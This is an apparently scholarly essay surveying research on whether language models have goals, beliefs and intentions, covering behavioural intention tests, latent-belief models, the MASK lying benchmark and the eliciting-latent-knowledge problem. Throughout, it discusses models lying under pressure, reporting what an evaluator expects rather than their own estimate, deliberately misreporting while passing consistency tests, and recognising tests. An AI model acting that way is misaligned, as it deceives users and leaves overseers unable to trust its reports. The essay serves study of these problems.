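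The measure becomes trivial if we allow any goal at all, because a model that always gives the same reply to the same question would get a perfect score for the goal of producing exactly those replies. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal, because the people measuring it may not have thought of the right one.

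The measure also cannot distinguish a final goal from a means to it. Suppose a model gives true answers only to gain people's trust, and their trust depends only on whether its answers are true. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that the model will score at least as high for giving true answers as for gaining trust.

### Would it still act if the outcome were certain?

A person who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were going to grow anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base their definition of intention on this thought. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that the outcome happened either way. We can write this as

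average utility of the action ≤ average utility of the alternative, with the outcome fixed.

The definition separates intended outcomes from side effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the car would burn.

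Sometimes no single outcome is enough to motivate an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and she would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore fix several outcomes at once. They require every outcome in the set to be necessary, so the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives, doesn't count as intended.

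We usually know neither an AI system's utilities nor its picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues propose a test based only on behaviour. The test involves guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system then acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with the video game CoinRun that rewarded a program for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Programs trained with coins in many different places did change course. The test can therefore distinguish a program that runs to the end from one that looks for the coin, even though both behave the same way on the original levels.

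Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another trial, the developer's instructions gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. These demonstrations used only a few prompts, so they show how the test works but not how reliable it is.

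We could use the same approach on the weather model by telling it that it will get full marks whatever it answers. If its answers then become careless, the marks were part of its reason for being accurate. If they stay accurate, we learn less, because a model that was aiming only for marks would have no reason to prefer either kind of answer. Ward and colleagues' proof that the behavioural test finds real intentions avoids this problem by assuming that an agent chooses an action over the alternative only when the action is strictly better for it. In a real test, we would have to give the model some reason to prefer a careless reply.

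The test also works only if we can fix an outcome without changing anything else, which is difficult when the only way to do so is to add words to a prompt. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English when a user asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. A promise of full marks could have similar side effects, such as making the model suspect that it is being tested. The model may also not believe the promise.

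Despite these problems, this approach gives us a reason to expect a model that is trying to get good marks to behave differently from one that is trying to inform the user, even on questions where both would normally give the same answer. A record of correct answers cannot give us a reason to expect this difference.

### A goal inside the network

A book that listed the correct answers to ten thousand questions about the weather would have a perfect record, but it wouldn't be trying to do anything. An interpretationist can reply that a book's behavior is too simple to need explaining in terms of beliefs and desires. Representationalists, who are among the main rivals of interpretationists, think instead that a system has an aim only if something inside it represents the result it is aiming for and helps cause the actions that lead there.

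On this view, we can't tell from the weather model's answers whether it is trying to tell the truth. Suppose one network estimates what the weather was, compares the possible answers with its estimate, and picks the one that fits. Another applies thousands of separate rules, such as one for warm days with low rainfall. The first has something inside it that could count as an aim, and the second probably doesn't, even if they give the same answers. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a real network, trained on the board game Othello, that may be closer to the second kind. Some researchers now suggest that it chooses moves by thousands of one-off rules instead of a few principles.

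If we found an internal state that selected the answers, we would still need to know what it represented. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with this state caught more flies, so natural selection favoured them. According to teleosemantic theories, whether the state represents flies or small, dark, moving objects depends on what natural selection favoured it for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough for the theory to apply to language models. But if the true answer and the evaluator's preferred answer are the same throughout training, the training history supports "this state represents the truth" no more than "this state represents what the evaluator will accept". As with the toad, we would have to see how the state responds in cases where the two differ.

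MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a network's internals could have advantages over their own measure. If researchers could work out the algorithm a network has learned, they might discover which outcomes it is directed towards, including in situations not covered by testing. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues described this research as still in its infancy. Since then, many researchers have searched networks' activations for signs of beliefs and aims, usually with small classifiers called probes.

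### Doubts about whether models intend anything

As Ward and colleagues note, Shanahan has warned against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. The best argument for this caution is based on how a language model produces a reply. When a user asks whether the sun shone, the network only calculates probabilities for the next word. Another program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. We can describe this whole process without mentioning the sun, the user or anything the network wants. If the calculation accounts for every word of the reply, a desire to inform the user seems to add nothing to the explanation.

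Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's output can have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, the words "the sun shone" on a user's screen are neither true nor false, like the same marks left on a beach by waves. The model could then be neither truthful nor honest, but users could still treat its words as a sign of what the weather was like, as they do with a thermometer reading.

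One reply is that words can be meaningful even if whatever produced them had no intentions. A photocopy of a letter, for example, means what the letter meant. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that even new text from a language model may inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from. But Goldstein and Levinstein report that, in Lederman and Mahowald's view, some kinds of output can be meaningful only if the model is a genuine speaker. Where the reply works, it explains how the model's words can have meaning, but it doesn't settle whether the model has aims.

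The claim that mechanism leaves no room for intentions is harder to defend, because it would apply to people too. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that neural mechanisms produce our own utterances. He doesn't think it helps much to ask whether a model understands what it writes, because understanding is hard to define. He is unsure whether he fully understands a sentence about elm, ash and beech trees, since he couldn't identify the trees. He asks about reasons instead. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe the other person may know it, and they have reasons for answering too. A model that answers a question about the weather might want the user to know what the weather was, or it might want to give a reply that people would approve of.

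Goldstein and Levinstein reply to several other objections. They argue that a model trained to predict text could still have a picture of the world, because such a picture could help it make predictions. Predicting the next words of a physics textbook, for example, is easier with some grasp of physics. They also reject the claim that models only memorise. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we use for hours on a clock. At first it memorised the examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on the new ones too.

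These are good replies to people who think that language models can't represent anything. They do much less to show that models have intentions, since a system could have an accurate picture of the world without wanting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein recognise this, and also mention that language models may be so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite fact about whether our concepts apply to them. So the sceptics may be right that "trying" is only a metaphor here. But the model's answer about sunshine would be no safer to rely on, because it could still depend on what the evaluator expects rather than on the weather, whether or not we call that an aim.

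### The network, the conversation or the persona

When a chatbot answers a question, it is unclear what, if anything, is trying to tell the truth. A single network can take part in thousands of conversations at once, perhaps writing a poem in one and playing chess in another. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to make sense of this, both as responses to the problem of instability.

The first way to assign aims to a model is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry. This fits Ward and colleagues' banana trial, where GPT-4 acquired its odd goal from the instructions at the start of the conversation and presumably had no such goal in others. If aims work this way, 300 correct answers in 300 conversations are the records of 300 agents. Those records would still be evidence about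 the next conversation, since the same network produces it, but a few words of instruction could give the next agent a different aim.

They also suggest that the network has one stable aim throughout, such as pleasing the user, and that its behaviour changes because different users want different things. The apparent instability would then be evidence of lying, because the model would sometimes write things it didn't believe, and people couldn't safely rely on its answers about sunshine. If the model is trying to please people, its answers should change with what the user seems to want to hear, whereas if it has only a patchwork of tendencies, they should also change with irrelevant details of wording.

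The aim could also belong to the persona, the character a chatbot presents to its users. Developers often try to give a chatbot the same character in every conversation, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes such a character in detail. A persona lasts longer than a conversation, but the same network can produce many personas, and a user can often get it to switch to a different one.

A network could write the lines of an honest character without aiming to be honest, just as a novelist can write the dialogue of an honest doctor. The doctor never lies to her patients, but her diagnoses are only as good as the novelist's knowledge of medicine, and the novelist may have her miss an illness for the sake of the plot. Similarly, the weather model might have learned to write like a forecaster its evaluators would consider honest. If asked about a day when the wind gauge had jammed, it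 might then answer like a forecaster who hadn't noticed, even if the network had detected the fault.

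## Whether a model has beliefs that its answers could report

Comparing a network to a novelist assumes that the network has beliefs of its own, such as that the wind gauge has jammed. Honesty also requires beliefs, because a model that takes nothing to be probable can give true or false answers but not honest or dishonest ones.

We can compare what people say with what they do. If someone says that the ice on a lake is safe but walks the long way round, we doubt that they believe it. A chatbot does little except write, so most of the evidence about its beliefs is what it writes. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines a model as believing something if it consistently says so, or says things that agree with it, when people ask it directly. This definition, which is close to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, makes belief easy to measure but almost the same as speech.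 A model that gave everyone the same false answer would believe that answer by definition, so it could never lie in reply to a direct question.

A model's writing may also fail to fit any single set of beliefs. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network that learned from 10,000 short documents in an invented encyclopedia, whose authors disagreed about the facts. Such a network writes documents that contradict one another, but it could keep to a single author's point of view within one document. Each document might seem to express a belief, even though the network as a whole had no settled view.

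To separate beliefs from utterances, we need to know whether a supposed belief predicts anything besides its own statement.

### One number behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a latent variable that each of its answers reflects imperfectly. If a model acts as if it has some degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that single value should predict the probability the model states, whether it recommends screening, and which bets it would accept. This makes the interpretationist's idea of belief measurable.

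They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a real patient's details, such as age, weight and smoking, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. It saw only what one innocent player could see. In the third, it read about two versions of a social-science survey experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average response.

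The model gave 16 outputs for each case: a probability as a number, one of five probability ranges, one of five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and 13 yes-or-no decisions. It chose its own standard for one of these decisions and was given a standard for each of the other 12.

Let *z* be the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient is ill. It can differ for every patient, and nobody observes it directly. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, Smolin and Wilder assume that

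logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0,

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The number *α*ⱼ measures how readily the model says yes to that question, and *β*ⱼ measures how sharply its choice depends on its belief. Suppose the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is one third. If *β* is 1, it says yes 33 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.2 and 67 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.5. If *β* is 3, these figures become 11 and 89 per cent. With a very large *β*, the model always says no below one third and always says yes above it.

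For the stated probability, they assume that

stated probability ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*).

This is a distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of *z*, and a larger *φ* means the AI model's statements cluster more closely around *z*. The two questions with five options use a formula like the one for decisions, but with four cut-off points. The statistical model assumes that the 16 outputs are independent once *z* is known, so any connection between them has to come from the belief.

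Requiring *β* to be positive means that a "yes" must become more likely as the belief gets stronger. Without some such restriction, any set of answers could pass the test, because the decimal places of a single *z* could encode a separate answer to every question and the formulas could decode each one.

The restriction comes from decision theory. If screening an ill patient has a benefit *B*, and screening a healthy one has a benefit *b* (probably negative), then the average benefit of screening is

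*z* × *B* + (1 − *z*) × *b*.

When *z* rises by 0.1, this benefit rises by 0.1 × (*B* − *b*), which is positive if screening does more good for the ill than for the healthy. Someone who acts on *z*, even carelessly, should therefore be more likely to screen when *z* is higher. If a model screened patients at 10 per cent and at 60 per cent but not at 30 per cent, we couldn't explain its choices by saying it had these beliefs and wanted to screen the ill.

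### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

They scored the predictions by concordance, which is the probability that the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model's outputs differed. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect predictions give 1. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in outputs. Concordance was much lower for less capable models. Their choices tracked the inferred belief, but weakly and with a lot of noise, whereas the most capable models came closer to switching their choice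 at a fixed level of belief.

Smolin and Wilder found little sign that anything beyond the single number drives the answers. Their predictions hardly changed when they added a second hidden number or, separately, allowed more flexible curves. For the most capable models, formulas estimated in two domains also predicted decisions well in the third. This is good evidence that the belief is more than a summary of the model's habits in one kind of task.

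The comparison with weaker models is less reliable because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 outputs. This excluded none of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases but 37 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.

They also examined how much we learn by asking the model for a probability. For the best models, this one answer achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, counting only performance above chance. For example, chance is a concordance of 0.50, so if all the other answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability gave 0.87, the proportion would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93 per cent. Weak models' stated probabilities were a much poorer guide to what those models would do.

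The strong models may be coherent because every prompt told them to give their reasoning before their answer. A capable model could estimate a probability in that reasoning, compare it with the standard in the prompt, and answer accordingly. People make decisions this way too, so this process doesn't show that the belief is fake. But the belief might then exist only once the model has written it down.

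### The same choice in three wordings

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three, which should lead to the same choice for anyone trying to get the best average result. In one set, the prompts described a threshold of 33.3 per cent, a bet at 2 to 1, and a missed case that costs twice as much as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, the choices work out as follows:

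| Wording | Say yes if | When *p* is 40 per cent | When *p* is 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability is at least 33.3 per cent | *p* ≥ 1/3 | Yes | No |
| Win 2 points if the patient is ill, lose 1 if not | 2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0 | Yes: average gain of 0.2 | No: average loss of 0.25 |
| A missed case costs 2, a false alarm costs 1 | 2*p* > 1 − *p* | Yes: 0.8 against 0.6 | No: 0.5 against 0.75 |

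Smolin and Wilder compared these instructed thresholds with those implied by the models' choices. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely in all three wordings. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized Chinese model, followed them less closely. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice when it was worded differently.

Smolin and Wilder think a model that changes its choice when the wording changes can still have a belief, because its choices under each wording may rise and fall with the same hidden number. The model may just be bad at turning this number into a probability or applying the rule in the prompt. They add that reluctance to bet might be ordinary risk aversion.

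### One belief or many

A belief could belong to the network or only to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without having to give a probability. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave them 25 probabilities per case from each model.

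About half of the variation among the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written before them. If the model writes about a patient's age in one piece of reasoning and his healthy weight in another, the probabilities that follow may cluster around different values, even though the network and the patient are the same.

In a further experiment, the researchers collected all 16 outputs after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. They could partly predict a model's outputs after one piece of reasoning from its outputs after another piece about the same case, so conversations with the same network tend to share beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of outputs followed the same piece of reasoning.

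When we ask a model for a probability, we measure what it believes in that conversation, and only indirectly what the network believes. This makes honesty harder to check, because we need to know what the model believed when it gave the answer. If a model says in one conversation that a patient is probably ill and in another that he probably isn't, it may be honest both times if its reasoning led it to different conclusions.

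### Stated confidence and action

Other experiments are less favourable. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on forecasting questions from Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for it and by reading off the probability the model gave to replying "T" (true) rather than "F" (false). They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

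If a model thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and the market price implies 60, it should bet that the event will happen. Pal and colleagues found that the models often bet the other way. No model bet in the direction of its own stated belief more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the test, and in many cases OpenAI's GPT-4o models bet against their stated beliefs more than half the time. Most of the models bet correctly on artificial examples such as a fair coin, so the failures weren't due to a general inability to bet.

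The models' bets were fairly consistent with one another, since their directions hardly changed when Pal and colleagues gave the models a different goal for their winnings. Seeing the market price may have changed the models' beliefs, but that could explain small or arbitrary bets more easily than bets that were usually in the wrong direction. A model that moved part of the way from 70 per cent towards the market's 60 should still have bet on the event, only less.

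Pal and colleagues also tested whether models keep the answers they are most confident in when challenged. They told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether the model changed it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always kept more confident answers at least as often as less confident ones, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to give up answers it had been more confident in.

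*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a closer match between models' stated beliefs and their decisions. Models decided whether to accept contracts to do tasks, and their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated. The test was more lenient than that of Pal and colleagues, who told the models what to maximise, because it allowed each model any preferences under which more profit was better.

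Smolin and Wilder's test is lenient in another way. A model that accepts a 2 to 1 bet only when it is 60 per cent confident bets badly, but its behaviour is still predictable from its belief. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Pal and colleagues, since a model can have a usable degree of belief and still apply it incorrectly. Smolin and Wilder's stronger models were also newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested.

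*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that don't require knowing a model's preferences. The tests assume that those preferences depend only on the model's action and whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, we could explain any pattern of choices by inventing a suitable preference for each patient.

One test is whether a stated probability reflects all the information that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability of disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the disease in only 40 of them. If the disease is more common among those 40 than among the other 60, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability leaves out. The other test is whether the model's choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

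Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks, using GPT-5 with two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information about the patient's condition beyond the stated probability. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the average error in predicting the condition by about 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Choices clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine combinations and clearly broke the rule in only one.

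Some of this extra information may come from the experiment's design. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer would influence the other. But if the model forms a slightly different belief in each conversation, the decision is a second measurement of the network's knowledge and adds information that the stated probability lacks. The model could then fail the test even if it reported its belief honestly each time. When Smolin and Wilder replaced the single stated probability with a belief inferred from all 16 outputs, the decisions of capable models contained little extra information.

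### Beliefs that break the rules of probability

A set of probabilities can guide a model's decisions without being consistent. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient is ill at 30 per cent if he smokes and 10 per cent if he doesn't, and puts the chance that he smokes at 50 per cent. It should then put the chance that he is ill at 20 per cent when it isn't told whether he smokes. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this rule, and that the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. Zhu and Griffiths had earlier found, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), that models' probabilities often depart from the rules of probability in the same systematic ways that people's do.

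Inconsistent probabilities can be exploited with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports such losses for the forecasts of 15 models. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, was only slightly inconsistent in its forecasts of share prices. Its guaranteed loss averaged about 0.2 per cent of the money staked and reached 1 per cent on six of 100 occasions.

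It would be too strict to conclude from these inconsistent numbers that models have no beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) points out that many strict definitions of belief would also exclude beliefs that people hold. For example, we still say that someone has beliefs about the weather even if they overestimate the chance of rain and wind together.

### Separating lies from errors

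If models have beliefs that we can measure, we can try to test whether they lie. The MASK benchmark does this by comparing what a model says under pressure with the answers it gives when asked neutrally. For example, the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. A model that believes this but writes 8 per cent in a press statement has lied, but if it believes the rate was 8 per cent, it has only made an error.

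Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief. They use another language model to extract the claim in each reply. When people labelled 150 examples, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86 per cent of the time.

Lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the falsehood. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't test whether the model had this intention. As a partial check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with their verdicts in 84 per cent of the cases where it gave a clear answer.

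The benchmark's honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model doesn't lie, including those where it evades the question or has no belief. This can make the score misleading. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13 per cent of examples and so scored 87, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73. But Llama gave an explicitly honest answer in only 14 per cent of examples, compared with 48 per cent for Claude. One of the benchmark's creators defended including evasions in the score, but acknowledged that the score misses lies of omission, in which a model misleads someone by leaving things out.

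Models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, and smaller models' lack of beliefs doesn't fully explain this. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation between computing power and honesty weakened but stayed negative.

More recent models score much higher. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an April 2026 Anthropic report, Claude Mythos Preview had a MASK honesty rate of 95.4 per cent, compared with 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A 2026 news headline, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, gives a figure for another model, apparently on the same benchmark.

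These are large improvements on the 2025 scores if Anthropic counted evasions in the same way. They could partly reflect models recognising the test, or training on similar scenarios, since 1,000 of the examples are public. Scale AI, which helped to create the benchmark, keeps a separate leaderboard based on private examples, which reduces the problem of training on similar scenarios.

Researchers can also raise the score without teaching a model any new facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes three methods of adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. The best one raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 54 to 81 per cent, with smaller gains in scenarios that involved statistics.

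### Coherent answers that report someone else's belief

Even a high MASK score doesn't show that a model's unpressured answers are what it believes.

Suppose the weather model's own information implies a 30 per cent chance of sunshine, but its evaluator would estimate 80 per cent. If the model has learned to answer as the evaluator would, it will state 80 per cent, accept a 2 to 1 bet on sunshine, and recommend the choice that suits a sunny day. The single probability 0.8 predicts all these answers, so the model would do well on Smolin and Wilder's test. It would also do well on MASK if it gave the same answer under pressure. But 0.8 is the evaluator's estimate, and none of the answers would reflect the model's own estimate of 0.3.

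A cruder kind of misreporting might be detectable. If a model halved every probability it stated but made decisions on its real belief, it would seem to start saying yes at about 17 per cent when the prompt set the threshold at 33. We couldn't tell from that alone, though, whether the model was understating its belief or applying the rule badly. Yamin and colleagues' test for extra information could help, but it compares the model's decisions with the patients' true conditions, so it wouldn't work for questions whose answers nobody can check.

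Smolin and Wilder's scenarios also gave the models little reason to misreport anything. In the Werewolf cases, for instance, they always took the side of an innocent player. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Such an agent would have coherent beliefs and give answers consistent with its decisions, but it would not be trying to tell us what it believed.

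## An honest reporter and a predictor of the evaluator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem of how developers could train a model to report its own estimate instead of the evaluator's. Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. An AI controls the building's machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI carries out the plans they would approve.

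Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. If the predictor predicts that footage correctly, it must in some sense have predicted the camera tampering too.

The developers therefore want to ask whether the diamond is really there. They add a second output, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly about scenes that people can't judge.

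Two different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude. If a plan removes the diamond but makes the camera show it still in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. The human simulator is a kind of evaluation simulator, a broader term that Friedl and colleagues use because the evaluator need not be a person.

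Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that works even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a way of training the reporter, and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. One such situation is enough to reject the method. Training on easy questions fails this test because the two reporters earn the same score, and nobody can say which one the algorithm would find. Adding more cameras did not satisfy them either, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool those too. In 2021 they were optimistic about significant progress by the end of 2022, but Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026.

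### Translating between world models

Christiano's formal version of the problem begins with a person's world model, which has four parts:

- *S*, the possible histories of the world, each of them a sequence of events
- *P*, the probability that the person gives to each history before looking
- Ω, the possible observations, such as videos
- *O*, a rule that gives the observation each history would produce.

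The AI sees the same videos but has its own histories *S′*, probabilities *P′* and rule *O′*. Its histories may be made of things unfamiliar to people. Where a person thinks of a cat or a tree, the AI may keep track of small moving parts or classify plants in some other way.

Words get their meaning from the person's model. A function called Answer takes a question and the person's probabilities, and gives a reply. After watching a video *ω*, an ideal person would reply to the question *q* with

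human answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

An honest AI first works out in its own terms what happened. It then uses a translation map *c*, which turns each history in *S′* into one in *S*:

honest answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *O′*(*s′*) = *ω*))).

Suppose someone asks whether there is a cat in a room, and the video shows one. Beforehand, the person gave a 10 per cent chance to there being a cat and, independently, a 1 in 10,000 chance to someone having hacked the camera to show one. After watching, the person's probability that there is a cat is

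0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.999.

But in this case a hacker is playing a recording, and the room is empty. The recording has a faint repeating pattern, which is noise in the person's model but a sign of a loop in the AI's model. The AI therefore gives a high probability to a hacked camera and an empty room. The map *c* translates this into the person's terms, so the honest answer is that there is no cat, while the human answer is that there is one.

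A simulator reaches the human answer by a roundabout translation. It can start from the AI's own history *s′*, work out which video that history would produce, and then ask what a person would infer from the video:

*c\**(*s′*) = *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *O′*(*s′*)).

When there is a real cat, both *c* and *c\** lead to a real cat. When someone has hacked the camera, *c* leads to a hacked camera, but *c\** still leads to a real cat. If the training scenes never fool people, the two maps give the same answers throughout training.

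The simulator may nevertheless be simpler to learn. Both reporters need the AI's world model and the rule for turning a person's probabilities into words. The honest reporter also needs *c*, while the simulator also needs the person's world model. The map *c* could be long, because it has to specify how people would classify everything the AI tracks. The person's world model could be fairly short if people arrived at it by looking for simple explanations of ordinary experience. It also describes the same world as the AI's model, so the AI can fill in some of it from what it already knows.

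A small difference in length could matter a lot. Suppose a learner's prior probability for a rule halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If *c* takes ten bits more than the person's world model, the prior odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1 in favour of the simulator. Training data that both reporters fit equally well won't change those odds.

Christiano is not very confident in this argument. One reply is that the AI's world model and *c* together imply most of the person's world model, so an AI that learned *c* would already have learned much of what it needs to predict people. The comparison is even less clear for language models. They learn from human writing, so they have probably learned a lot about what people believe, which makes simulation easy. But their concepts come largely from the same writing, which should make translation easy too.

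Developers might be able to penalise the roundabout translation directly. Suppose the hacked camera's recording visibly skipped, but the situation was otherwise almost identical. A person would notice the skip, so *c\** would now lead to a hacked camera instead of a real cat. The honest map doesn't jump like this, so training could reward maps that change smoothly. But developers would need to identify neighbouring situations inside the AI's world model, which is hard to do without going through the videos again.

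Even an honest translation loses information. If an AI keeps track of bacteria and the person it is talking to has no concept of them, *c* can describe Alice as ill but not explain why. This may matter less than it seems, because people can still ask about the effects they understand.

### The weather station as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues prove results about training and set translation aside. They use causal influence diagrams, in which a circle stands for a fact about the world, a square for a decision, and a diamond for a score. Arrows between circles show what causes what. An arrow into a square shows that the decision-maker has that information.

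In the diagram for the weather model, arrows run from sunshine to the readings for temperature, rainfall and wind, because sunshine affects all three. Arrows also run from the readings and the question to the model's answer. The score depends on the question, the readings and the answer. There is no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers can't base the score on something they didn't measure.

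A variable is observable to a decision-maker if an arrow runs from it to their decision, and latent otherwise.

A distribution shift replaces the probabilities of one or more variables and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. For instance, the temperature readings might have an average of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C in training. If the model then receives reports from a hotter country, these might become 20°C and 4°C. A jammed wind gauge is also a shift, because it always reads "no wind" whatever the weather.

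Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a way of answering to every possible shift. An agent is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest possible average score after every shift. No real model meets this standard, so the theorems describe an ideal that models might approach.

### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers (its own best guesses) are exactly the true ones, provided that its observations settle the matter. The proof has three steps:

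1. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible after every shift must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. If *δ* is the average score it loses compared with the best possible answers, the error in its probabilities is at most *K* × *δ*, where *K* is a constant that depends on the environment.
2. If the observations settle the matter, a perfectly accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1.
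3. The agent therefore gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − *Kδ*, and gives any other answer at most *Kδ*. Once *Kδ* is below one half, the true answer is its best guess.

For example, if *K* is 5 and the agent loses an average of 0.04 points, it gives the true answer a probability of at least 80 per cent.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent's answers must affect nothing except its own score, which isn't true of a chatbot whose users act on its advice. The best way of answering must also depend on what the world is like. The theorem would cover the weather model's answers about sunshine only if the readings together determined whether the day was sunny, and they don't, because a warm, dry day can be sunny or overcast.

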